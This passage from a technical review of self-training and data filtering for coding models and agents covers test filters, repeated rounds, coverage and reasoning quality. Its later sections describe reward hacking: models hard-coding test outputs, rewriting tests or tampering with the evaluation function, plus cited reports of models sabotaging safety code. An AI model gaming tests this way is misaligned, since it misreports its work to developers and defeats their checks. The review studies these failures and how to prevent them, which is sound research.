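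Compared with training on all 10,000 runs, dropping the failed runs gained 2.4 points, and masking their harmful steps gained 3.7. Slinko and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points for the 1.3-point difference between the two methods. But they also found that models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, so the comparison needs more models trained with each method. Pass@7 was the same for both methods.

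Training on the failed runs alone raised the score by 21.5 points, about 90% of the 23.9-point gain from training on passing runs. The student evidently learned mostly how to work as an agent, and it learned that almost as well from a strong teacher's failures as from its successes. This fits the suspicion that much of the first gain from self-training comes from learning to use the tools, but it isn't conclusive, because a weak model's failures may contain far fewer good steps.

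The critic marked 4.1% of the steps in passing runs and 7.1% of the steps in failed runs as harmful. Runs averaged about 22 steps in a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, so this is roughly one harmful step per passing run. The estimate is uncertain because the critic found only 28% of the steps that people had marked as harmful, and about 40% of its "harmful" labels were wrong.

These errors may explain why also masking steps in passing runs lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. The critic compared each step with the shortest correct path it could find, so it might mark a detour as harmful even if the detour gave the agent information it needed for the fix.

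The critic in this experiment was a stronger model, and labelling the 5,000 failed runs cost $660. If a self-training loop used such a critic, some of the gain would come from the critic's knowledge. Masking formatting errors avoids this, because the scaffold detects them automatically. Another option is to discard a whole run because of its steps. In *Context as a Tool*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) train agents to summarize their own history during long runs. They remove failed runs and runs in which the agent summarizes too often for little benefit.

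### GLM-4.6 with and without a filter

Unfiltered runs had a far worse effect in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), which trained GLM-4.6, a large open model, on its own runs. The tasks come from nine real projects and often involve up to five successive changes, each building on the agent's earlier edits. A comparison on 1,181 task descriptions gave the following scores (maximum 1):

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter |
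|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench, retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

The filter used GLM-4.6 itself, rather than tests, to compare each patch with the developers' real one and score it from 0 to 1. If the score was below 0.8, the agent received written feedback and could revise its patch up to three times before the filter discarded the run. This feedback could contain hints about the developers' patch, because the model judging the patches had seen it.

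The gain over the untrained model is small and comes entirely from SciCode. Without that benchmark, the average falls from 0.491 to 0.485. The SciCode scores are consistent with a set of 65 problems, in which case the number solved would have risen from 4 to 11.

Wrong patches alone cannot easily explain the collapse without the filter. The paper describes the unfiltered set only as raw trajectories from the same 1,181 descriptions. The set could have included runs that broke off, repeated themselves or contained malformed tool calls, as well as complete runs that ended in a wrong patch. In the previous experiment, training on Claude's failed runs greatly improved a student model, so failure alone need not be so damaging. In theory, training a model on a representative sample of its own output should change the model very little.

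Training GLM-4.6 on a version of the dataset with 2,786 runs on isolated changes, instead of linked ones, lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified to 0.166. The general description of the method implies that these runs had passed the filter too. If so, something about the data other than its correctness, such as a mismatch between the scaffolds used for training and testing, can also sharply lower scores. The paper attributes the drop to the lack of linked tasks.

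The main dataset, with only 239 runs, did better. It raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.608 to 0.632 on SWE-bench Verified, or about 12 more tasks out of 500, and from 0.157 to 0.231 on Toolathlon. The SWE-bench Verified gain is much smaller than the 72-billion-parameter model's 9 points, perhaps because a stronger model has less to learn about using its tools.

### Replacing the tests altogether

Setting up a project so that its tests can be run can take more work than generating the agent's runs. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) skips this setup and uses a teacher model, usually GLM-4.5-Air.

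1. The teacher receives a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction to fix some kind of problem related to it. It produces a first patch.
2. The teacher writes a description of that change in the style of a pull request, a developer's proposal to change a project.
3. In a new run, the teacher sees only the description and tries to reproduce the change.
4. The filter calculates the share of lines in the first patch that also appear in the second.

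Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on runs that reproduced at least a minimum share of lines, varying that minimum from 0 (no filter) to 1 (every line). With up to 7,400 runs, all the thresholds gave similar scores on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suggest that even an incorrect run can teach useful skills, such as turning an intention into an edit. Their best model, which used a stronger teacher, scored 49.5%, compared with 24.4% for Qwen3-32B before this training.

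This experiment is weaker evidence against test filters than it may appear. The thresholds measure agreement between two attempts by the same teacher. Nobody tested the first patch, so a second patch that reproduces every line of it can still be wrong. A more direct comparison trained the student on 4,776 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet from each of two methods. The student scored 30.0% with runs whose patches fully matched the first attempt and 25.3% with test-checked runs from SWE-smith. The two methods use different tasks, so the result does not isolate the effect of the tests. The finding may also not carry over to self-training, where unfiltered runs cannot teach the student a stronger model's skills.

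Some evidence from distillation favors executing code to select training data. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) compared two ways of selecting agents' runs on command-line tasks. One kept runs that passed checking code written for each task, and the other kept runs that GPT-5.1 judged successful without executing anything. At every size from 1,000 to 8,000 runs, the student model trained on runs that passed the checks scored higher on Terminal-Bench 1.0, with the clearest advantage at up to 4,000.

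A trained verifier is a compromise between the two. *Dockerless* (2026) trains a model to explore a project, ask and answer questions about a patch, and decide whether it is correct, without running tests. Training the verifier still requires tests. A teacher judges patches whose test results are known, and a filter keeps the teacher's reasoning only if the teacher's verdict matches those results. The verifier can therefore learn the errors in those tests, and the filter can keep faulty reasoning that reaches the right verdict.

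## Repeated rounds: gains and plateaus

Self-training can in principle be repeated, since a better model solves more problems and so has more programs to learn from. In experiments that report a score for each round, the first round usually brings much of the improvement, and later rounds bring smaller gains or lower the score. The 72-billion-parameter agent went through one round before its developers switched to reinforcement learning.

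### ReST-EM: training scores rise while test scores fall

On the introductory APPS problems, ReST-EM raised PaLM 2-S*'s test score by 5.6 points and the larger PaLM 2-L's by 6.4. Singh and colleagues report that most of the gain came from the first round. Further rounds lowered scores on the APPS test problems and HumanEval, while training scores kept rising roughly linearly.

On competition mathematics, by contrast, the test score kept improving after the first round, though only slightly. Singh and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the drop on APPS comes from overfitting, meaning that the model learns details of the training problems that don't help with other problems. APPS has 2,342 training problems and the mathematics set has 7,500, so overfitting would affect APPS more.

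Because each round of ReST-EM restarts from the base model, a drop in the second round must come from the second training set or from chance differences between fine-tuning runs. The model that generates the second set has already trained on passing programs for the same problems, and it may repeat what it has memorized. LLaMA-33B apparently did something similar in the RFT experiments.

Developers could draw more samples in a single round instead of adding rounds. Singh and colleagues tried this in mathematics with PaLM 2-L. One round with three times the usual number of solutions per problem scored 40.3%, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Three ordinary rounds use as many samples as the enlarged single round, so the 1.6-point difference suggests that sampling from an updated model is better. The evidence is weak because the researchers lacked the resources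 to repeat the runs and saw signs elsewhere that results vary by chance.

### Dr. Boot: nine rounds and nine chances

Van der Vleuten measured his models on validation problems after each of nine rounds. On MBPP the score jumped after the first round, fell for a few rounds and later peaked again. The jump is weak evidence that self-training helped, because Dr. Boot trains on the reference solution wherever the model fails. The first round therefore includes much ordinary fine-tuning, and the original CodeT5 had not been fine-tuned on these problems.

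On APPS, the plain version of Dr. Boot soon levelled off when scored on one greedy answer per problem. With two randomly sampled programs per problem, the score rose in almost every round up to the seventh. Later rounds may therefore have improved the model's alternative answers more than its first choice, although scores from two random programs are also noisier than scores from one greedy program.

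Van der Vleuten tested the best of the nine rounds, and he notes that each round gave another chance of a lucky score. His three ordinary fine-tuned models had a standard deviation of 0.96 points on MBPP. If runs vary that much and follow a bell curve, the best of nine would score about 1.4 points above the average, which is more than the plain version's lead of 0.9 points. Only part of that luck would carry over from the validation problems to the test problems. Van der Vleuten thinks the variation is probably too small to be a serious concern, but he proposes the right check, which is to run ordinary fine-tuning ten times and pick the best model in the same way.

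### UCoder: six rounds without supplied problems or tests

In *UCoder*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer series with more recent models. They started from the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter base versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and had each model write its own problems and tests.

1. The model writes programming problems, rates their difficulty and outlines solutions.
2. It writes about 100 tests for each problem.
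3. It writes 128 programs for each problem. The filter drops programs that fail to run on more than a fifth of the tests.
4. The filter groups the remaining programs by which tests they pass, and selects the largest group.
5. Within that group it picks the program that runs on the most tests, and uses the probability that the model assigns to the text to break ties.
6. The model trains on the selected programs.

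This is a version of the agreement check described earlier, and it assumes that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. Wu and colleagues prove that if two wrong programs give the same output on any one test with probability at most p, and there are enough correct programs, the chance that the largest group contains a wrong one is at most n²p^m, for n programs and m tests. With 128 programs and 100 tests, the bound is about 3 in a million when p is 0.8, but 44% when p is 0.9. At 0.95 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A common mistake, such as starting a running maximum at zero, breaks the assumption that wrong programs fail in different ways.

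The table shows the average of the ten scores that Wu and colleagues report for each round, and also lists one of them, LiveCodeBench, separately. Some of the ten scores overlap. For example, HumanEval is included both with and without extra tests.

| Round | 7B average | 7B LiveCodeBench | 14B average | 14B LiveCodeBench | 32B average | 32B LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.2% | 13.0% | 50.9% | 22.1% | 54.4% | 22.1% |
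| 1 | 49.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% | 17.6% | 54.9% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 46.9% | 14.5% | 51.6% | 19.1% | 54.2% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 48.1% | 21.4% | 51.9% | 18.3% | 54.4% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 46.9% | 14.5% | 51.6% | 22.1% | **55.9%** | 21.4% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 20.6% | **53.8%** | 20.6% | 54.9% | 22.9% |
| 6 | **52.3%** | 22.9% | 53.4% | 22.9% | 54.9% | 22.9% |

The 7B model did best in the sixth round, gaining 8.1 points over round 0. The 14B model gained 2.9 points by its best round, the fifth, and the 32B model gained 1.4 by its best, the fourth. The 32B model's scores moved by about a point between rounds with no clear trend, so its gain could be mostly luck in choosing the best round. On LiveCodeBench, neither of the two larger models ever scored more than 0.8 points above its starting score.

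Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more because they contain knowledge that they do not yet use reliably. With ReST-EM, however, the larger PaLM 2 model gained slightly more. The difference may depend on how much room the benchmark leaves for improvement, since the 32B model already solved 86.2% of MBPP problems at round 0.

The 7B results for rounds 2 and 4 are identical on all ten scores, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models. Round 3 also repeats three scores from round 0. At least some of these rows probably contain copying errors, so the dip in the middle of the 7B series deserves little weight.

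The round 0 model had already been trained, apparently through one round of self-training. Wu and colleagues describe it as trained on seed data, and its scores exactly match those listed for the full UCoder method in their comparison of selection methods. On HumanEval the untrained 7B model scored 61.6%, round 0 scored 77.4% and round 6 scored 83.5%, so most of the gain came before round 1. On MBPP the score fell from 76.9% to 72.0% at round 0 and then rose to 85.2%, a gain of 13.2 points over round 0 but only 8.3 over the untrained model.

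The comparison of selection methods gives some support to choosing the largest group. On average over the same ten scores, choosing the largest group beat choosing at random among successful programs by 2.6 points for the 7B model, 1.9 for the 14B model and 2.8 for the 32B model. The comparison covers only one round, so it does not show whether the advantage lasts.

### Finding the cause of a plateau

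Gains can plateau even when nothing has gone wrong. The first round often teaches a model the expected form of an answer, such as a single complete function or a well-formed command. Once the model has learned this, later rounds have to improve the programming itself, which is harder.

Several other causes can produce the same flat curve. Each one calls for a different measurement.

| Possible cause | What to measure in each round | Result that would point to this cause |
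|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to few problems | Pass rates on the training problems and on new problems of the same kind | The gap widens, but less so if the same number of programs covers more problems |
| No new problems becoming solvable | Training problems solved for the first time | No more than extra samples from the previous model would solve |
| Loss of variety | Distinct passing programs per problem, and pass@k at large k | Both fall while pass@1 rises |
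| Accumulated false positives | Share of passing samples that fail a larger set of tests | The share rises |
| Chance | Scores of several fine-tuning runs on the same data | Runs differ as much as rounds do |

Overfitting could explain the widening gap in ReST-EM, but so could an accumulation of false positives. A model that learns to exploit weak tests will score higher on the training problems but not elsewhere. Running extra tests on the training problems would distinguish the two explanations, because a memorized correct program would still pass, while a false positive would often fail. The share of false positives did not grow during training in Zhang's reinforcement-learning experiment, which makes overfitting a somewhat more likely explanation for the ReST-EM gap, though the training methods differ.

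Counting newly solved problems requires a control, because extra samples find new solutions even when the model has learned nothing. For a problem with a pass rate of 1%, drawing 128 samples instead of 64 from the same model raises the chance of finding a passing program from 47% to 72%. A second round of 64 samples therefore shows that training helped with such problems only if the two rounds together solve more than 72% of them.

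### Variety and pass@k

Training can raise pass@1 while reducing the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 40% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%, but average pass@100 falls from 93% to 55%, because the model has almost stopped solving the second problem.

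A small cap on programs per problem can contribute to this. If 5% of the passing programs for a problem use an unusual method, a random sample of ten omits that method about 60% of the time. A model that fitted such a sample perfectly would never use the method on that problem again.

ReST-EM shows no such loss. Singh and colleagues found that the trained PaLM 2-L beat the base model at every value of k they tried, usually by the widest margin at k = 1. When the model wrote 64 mathematics solutions and the most common answer was taken, it scored 48.8% after training, compared with 44.0% before. NExT also made gains at pass@25.

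Later work on reinforcement learning found the opposite at large k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

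Yue and colleagues ran their code experiments on two open models that other teams had trained. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with 832 steps of reinforcement learning on 12,000 contest problems. They tested it on 279 LiveCodeBench problems and on the versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests. The other was DeepCoder-14B, which they tested only on LiveCodeBench. They report the same crossing pattern for code as for mathematics, and conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write.

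That conclusion depends on how reliable pass@k is at large k. In mathematics a model can guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind rare successes by hand. Among the hardest school problems that each model solved, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained one. They did not consider this check necessary for code, because passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible.

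But a wrong program can pass weak tests without any guessing. If each attempt at a problem the model cannot solve has a 1% chance of being a false positive, pass@128 for that problem is 72%. A base model that writes more varied wrong programs would benefit more than a trained model that repeats itself. False positives could therefore explain part of the base model's lead on code, though the extra tests for HumanEval and MBPP should limit the effect on those benchmarks.

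### When training widens coverage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that reinforcement learning can raise or lower coverage. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The base model rarely solved this task, so it had more room to improve.

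The choice of training problems also mattered. Cheng and colleagues trained a second version of the Qwen model on the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 coding problems. On CodeContests at large k, one version did better than the base model and the other did worse. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow coverage. They also cite a 2025 study by Liu and others in which prolonged training broadened coverage.

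They compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after mathematics training. A language model sorted 16 responses to each of 240 questions by their main approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drops on coding benchmarks. One coding task was to find the smallest difference between two elements of a list that are at least a given distance apart. The base model used three approaches in its 16 responses, and the trained model used binary search in all 16. The model had trained only on mathematics, so repeated practice on coding problems did not cause its narrower range on code.

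About 13% of the trained model's responses used an approach that did not appear among the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Those approaches may not be new to the model. If the base model uses an approach 3% of the time, there is a 61% chance that it won't appear in any of 16 responses.

Cheng and colleagues explain both directions with a two-step model in which the language model picks a strategy and then carries it out. In their analysis, training removes some strategies and leaves the base model's relative preferences among the rest unchanged. This resembles the filtered distribution in self-training, where passing programs keep their relative probabilities. Training hurts when strategies that worked on the training problems crowd out those a new problem requires.

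They turn this into a condition for narrower coverage, assuming that a valid strategy always leads to a correct answer. Suppose training removes every working strategy for at least a fraction α of the problems, and the base model's success rate is log(4/α)/N or lower on at most a fraction α/4 of all problems. The base model then leads at pass@N by more than α/2. With α = 0.2 and N = 1,024, the success-rate threshold is about 0.3%. If training made a fifth of the problems unsolvable, and the base model was at or below that threshold on no more than 5% of all problems, the base model would lead by more than 10 points. The trained model can lead instead when the base model's successes are too rare to show up in N attempts and training makes them more common.

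ReST-EM's result is compatible with this work. Singh and colleagues ran few rounds and compared the trained model with a pretrained one. The pretrained model had more to learn about the form of an answer, and learning that would help at every k. Yue and colleagues' code experiments started from models already trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. The two studies also used different values of k and sampling temperatures, so the contrast between their results does not show that self-training preserves variety better than reinforcement learning.

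### Generating new problems

If a loop stalls because it has used up its problems, new problems should restart it. Haluptzok and colleagues tried this with a loop that generated new puzzles, using only 155 human-written puzzles as examples. A filter removed about half of the generated puzzles because they were duplicates, Python could not parse them, or they had trivial answers, such as any whole number from −10 to 100. For each remaining puzzle, the training set included up to eight of the shortest correct solutions.

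The first round brought a large gain. The second used forty times as many puzzle-solution pairs but brought only a small gain, so Haluptzok and colleagues decided a third wasn't worth the cost. Overfitting to a small number of puzzles cannot easily explain a plateau with a million pairs, unless the puzzles were very similar. There is some evidence that they were, because when the researchers mapped samples of the puzzles by similarity, those from smaller models formed tighter clusters than those from larger ones.

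Their experiments with different puzzle writers suggest another reason. The table shows the share of 228 test puzzles that the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model solved within 100 attempts, after training on a million pairs from each source.

| Who wrote the pairs | Did an interpreter check them? | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.5% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | Yes | 15.4% |
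| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | Yes | 18.9% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion (itself) | Yes | 20.6% |
| Codex | No | 21.5% |
| Codex | Yes | 38.2% |

The larger model gained 13.1 points from training on its own puzzle-solution pairs and 7.9 points from training on pairs from a model about a twentieth of its size. The smaller model's pairs probably contained few advanced methods, so much of the gain may have come from learning what puzzles and solutions look like. That would explain why a second round added so little.

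The last two rows show that, for generated problems, the advantage of using Codex almost disappeared without the interpreter's check. The checked set contained only correct solutions, but it may also have contained easier puzzles, since a puzzle without a correct solution could not enter it.

UCoder applies the same idea to problems described in English, and its two larger models also gained little after the first numbered round. The agents that generated their own repair tasks gained only one or two points without a teacher. New problems are useful only if the model solves them some of the time, but not always, and a model that only imitates its existing problems may produce few of that kind. Haluptzok and colleagues also warn against simply asking for harder puzzles, because puzzles that differ too much from the test puzzles may not help.

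### Relabelling failed programs

A program that fails one task may correctly solve another. In the earlier example, three programs sorted the list and returned the second-to-last item, so they gave 4 for [4, 4, 1] when the task required 1. If the task consists only of inputs and outputs, the loop can replace the expected outputs with the program's own. The program then solves a new task in which [1, 2, 3] gives 2, [4, 4, 1] gives 4 and [10, 7] gives 7.

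CodeIt and SOAR use this kind of relabelling on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of colored grids. Relabelling addresses the coverage problem because even a task the model has never solved supplies training examples. It also avoids false positives on the relabelled task, because the program's output defines the right answer.

The new tasks may still be poor training data. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would become a correct solution to a pointless task, so the loop needs a way to choose among the tasks. Relabelling is also harder when the task is described in English. A person or the model would have to write a new description of what the program does, and the tests cannot check whether that description is accurate.

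### Changing the sampling settings between rounds

A sampling temperature that suits the first round may reduce the variety of sampled programs by the third. In the earlier example, sampling at temperature 0.7 turned a 60% preference for one of two passing programs into 77% after three rounds. Sampling the third-round model at a temperature of about 2.9 would restore the original split.

Real models do not fit their samples perfectly, so developers would have to find the right temperature by measurement. Before each round, they could try several temperatures on a small set of problems and choose the one that gives the most distinct passing programs across the most problems. B-STaR, a variant of STaR, similarly adjusts its sampling temperature and selection threshold during training. Such adjustments should help if a lack of variety is limiting the gains. They would do little for a loop whose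 tests accept wrong programs, and a higher temperature could make that problem worse by producing more wrong programs.

### Repeated rounds and online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning should be less affected by outdated samples than repeated rounds of self-training are, but a fair comparison requires the same starting model and the same problems. In the agent experiment by Golubev and colleagues, reinforcement learning started from the self-trained model, so the experiment does not allow a fair comparison.

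Cheng and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning from the same two starting models. Fine-tuning lowered scores on many tasks outside mathematics, and on all such tasks for the Gemma model. But the fine-tuning examples were 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B, so this was distillation. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the Gemma model's scores fell more because its style differed more from the teacher's. A model that trains on its own programs does not have this mismatch.

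In their theory, reinforcement learning reinforces every valid strategy the model uses, while fine-tuning reinforces only those in the training set, and a set of ten programs can easily miss a rare strategy. This difference could apply to self-training. But in the same theory, reinforcement learning preserves the rarer strategies only if it includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Without the penalty, the model settles on the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

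The number of samples also differs greatly. Cheng and colleagues ran 200 steps with 512 problems per step and 16 responses per problem, or about 1.6 million responses. ReST-EM on APPS generates about 150,000 programs per round, so the same number of samples would be enough for almost eleven rounds. A comparison that stopped self-training after one or two rounds would mix the effect of the method with that of the larger number of samples.

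## Selecting by reasoning quality as well as by tests

Because the test filter runs only the program, it can keep a response whose reasoning is wrong, irrelevant or aimed at the tests instead of the task. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write that reasoning too.

### Four responses that pass the same tests

The earlier task of finding the second-largest distinct value came with three tests: [1, 2, 3] should give 2, [4, 4, 1] should give 1, and [10, 7] should give 7. The four responses below pass all three. The last column shows what each program returns for an untested list, [1, 2, 3, 4], where the right answer is 3.

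| Response | Reasoning | Program | Result for [1, 2, 3, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Duplicates don't count, so remove them, sort, and take the second-to-last value | Does exactly that | 3 |
| Lucky guess | The task asks for the middle value | Removes duplicates and returns the middle value, or the lower of two middle values | 2 |
| Unrelated reasoning | Go through the list once, keeping the two largest values | Removes duplicates and sorts | 3 |
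| Written for the tests | The tests expect 2, 1 and 7 | Returns those values for those three lists, and 0 otherwise | 0 |

Adding [1, 2, 3, 4] to the tests would filter out the lucky guess and the program written for the tests. No test can filter out the response with unrelated reasoning, because its program is correct. Training on that response could still teach the model to describe one method and use another.

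Writing a program for the tests instead of the task is called test exploitation, a form of reward hacking. Unlike the accidental false positives discussed earlier, it requires the model to know something about the tests or be able to change them. *SimHack* (2026) studies both cases on LeetCode problems. In one set, the model can overwrite the checks in the tests, and in the other, it sees example tests and can hard-code their outputs. Extra hidden tests catch hard-coding, but they don't help if the model can overwrite them too.

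A response can contain both a correct program and an attempt to tamper with the evaluation. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to try to modify the evaluation function in nearly all its responses, even when its answer was correct. A filter that ran those answers on untouched tests would keep the correct ones, and fine-tuning on the full responses would reinforce the tampering.

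### Exploits that get through the filter

A few exploits in a filtered training set can have large effects later. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit two files, one with the puzzle and one with its test. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The researchers can check the arithmetic separately, so they know when the model passed by solving the original puzzle.

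OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 responses, of which 15,599 passed a test filter. Fewer than 200 of these, or about 1.2%, were exploits, which o4-mini sometimes wrote when it could not find a solution. The team fine-tuned smaller models on the filtered set, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests.

After fine-tuning alone, the models almost never exploited the tests on these puzzles. Several learned to do so during later reinforcement learning, but the same models did not when they skipped the fine-tuning. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the tests on 96% of puzzles with greedy decoding, almost always by rewriting the test. When the researchers removed the exploits before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, the model's exploit rate stayed near zero. It then solved about 78% of the puzzles without exploiting the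 tests, the best result of any countermeasure they tried.

The habit of hard-coding answers also carried over to ordinary programming. On HumanEval, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and used an AI monitor to flag hard-coded answers among the solutions that passed them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the flagged share rose from 3% before training to 38% after both stages. These rates are approximate because the monitor's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

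Models differ in how easily they learn exploits. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to exploit the puzzles even after fine-tuning on the contaminated set, while two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar difference. GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on some kinds of exploit used other kinds more often, while Qwen models showed a significant increase only when explicitly asked to exploit the tests.

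The Countdown-Code experiment combined distillation with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that self-training alone would amplify exploits. But fine-tuning on programs that pass the tests makes any exploits among them more probable, just as it does other false positives. The risk is again greatest on hard problems, where genuine solutions are rare.

Reports from AI companies also suggest that training a model to pass a check can affect more than the programs that pass it. OpenAI took copies of its o3 model from several stages of a reinforcement-learning run and trained them in pairs on invented documents in which a grader and another authority had opposite preferences, at first about neutral features of coding style. Copies from later in the run sided with the grader more. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic report by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which Claude models that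 learned to exploit coding tests later sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. Both reports concern reinforcement learning, not filtered fine-tuning.

### More exploitation after removing every exploit

Test exploitation can increase even when the training set contains no exploiting programs. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini. Each programming problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the wrong test as a special case, so an honest program would fail it.

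1. The model wrote responses with an extra system prompt, an instruction placed before the problem. It told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing the wrong ones, and warned that it would not be rewarded otherwise. An AI judge found special-casing in 28% of the responses.
2. The team drew ten responses per problem, selected ones without special-casing, and discarded any exploits that remained. They also inspected the set by hand and removed two or three exploits that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
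3. They removed the system prompt from these examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the original problems and the honest responses.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model exploited the tests significantly more often than before training. When the team trained on the same examples with the system prompt left in, exploitation fell. The filter had removed exploiting programs in both cases, so the difference came from the prompt.

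*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* attributes the increase to the reasoning that came with the honest programs. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one response, the model noticed that a test gave the wrong minimum of 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding a condition to get around the error, then wrote a correct function. Training on such responses without the system prompt teaches the model to consider special-casing when nobody has asked for it, and it may then do so more often.

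Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a tendency to another through data that seem unrelated to it. This mainly happens between models that share the same starting point. To test for it, the team trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Exploitation rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high rates. But in every model, training without the system prompt led to more exploitation than training with it, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may have contributed to the larger effect in GPT-4o-mini.

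Readers of the post suggested a more direct test, training on the programs without the reasoning, and one of the researchers agreed that it would be valuable. The experiment was also small and covered one kind of task, plus a multiple-choice version with a similar result. According to the post, the effect is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests.

A self-training loop that uses the same prompt for sampling and training more closely resembles the run in which exploitation fell. The result is more relevant to loops that remove information from the prompt before fine-tuning, as STaR does with its hint.

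### Asking for the exploit during training

Changing the training prompt can also reduce test exploitation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on MBPP solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. During training, they added an instruction to write a program that passes that test but fails on other inputs. They removed the instruction when they evaluated the model.

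The trained model exploited tests less often and wrote more correct programs than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction. Wichers and colleagues tried four instructions, and with two of them the model solved more problems than it had before training, although every training example was an exploit. They suggest that it still learned from these examples to follow instructions and write valid code. The instructions did not significantly reduce performance when the training data contained no exploits, so developers could use them without knowing whether their data contained any.

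The fine-tuning loss may explain both this result and the GPT-4o-mini result. Suppose a sentence about special-casing a test has a probability of 0.5 when the prompt asks for special-casing, but 0.01 when it does not. The sentence then contributes a loss of 0.69 with the request and 4.6 without it. Training without the request would therefore change the model much more, and the change would apply to ordinary prompts. However, none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen base model exploit the test more, so this explanation doesn't fully account for why they worked.

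The technique worked less well in reinforcement learning. When Khalifa and colleagues used it on their contaminated model, exploitation fell below 20%, but the model also solved fewer puzzles without exploits early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the exploits before fine-tuning worked better. Asking for the exploit therefore seems most useful when developers suspect that their data contain exploits but cannot identify them.

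*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method that adds labels describing how a response will be evaluated, so the model can learn to behave differently under weak and strong checks. The paper's two experiments are small and intended only as a proof of concept.

### A judge and a measure of usefulness

A loop could also examine the reasoning and keep only passing samples whose reasoning is good. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge's assessment of the reasoning with a measure of whether it helps another model. A planner model writes the reasoning, and an executor model reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the program. Only the planner is trained.

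The judge scores the reasoning from 0 to 1 without seeing the program. To train it, the researchers took good reasoning for 3,000 programming problems and 3,000 school mathematics problems, then had a language model insert errors such as a missing edge case or an unsuitable algorithm. Another language model rated each version on several criteria, including whether it showed an understanding of the task and whether its steps were coherent.

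The measure of usefulness, called uplift, is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. The researchers estimated each rate from three programs. The planner's reward is

0.5 × test result + 0.5 × judge's score × uplift.

Suppose the program passes, the judge's score is 0.8, and the executor succeeds in two of three attempts with the reasoning and one of three without it. The reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1/3, or 0.63. If the reasoning doesn't change the executor's success rate, the second term is zero, however convincing the reasoning sounds.

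The table shows average scores on four code benchmarks for a planner and executor based on Qwen2.5-7B. The training method was reinforcement learning.

| Reward for the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Tests only | 52.3% |
| Tests and judge's score | 51.6% |
| Judge's score × uplift, without the test term | 52.7% |
| Tests and judge's score × uplift | 54.9% |

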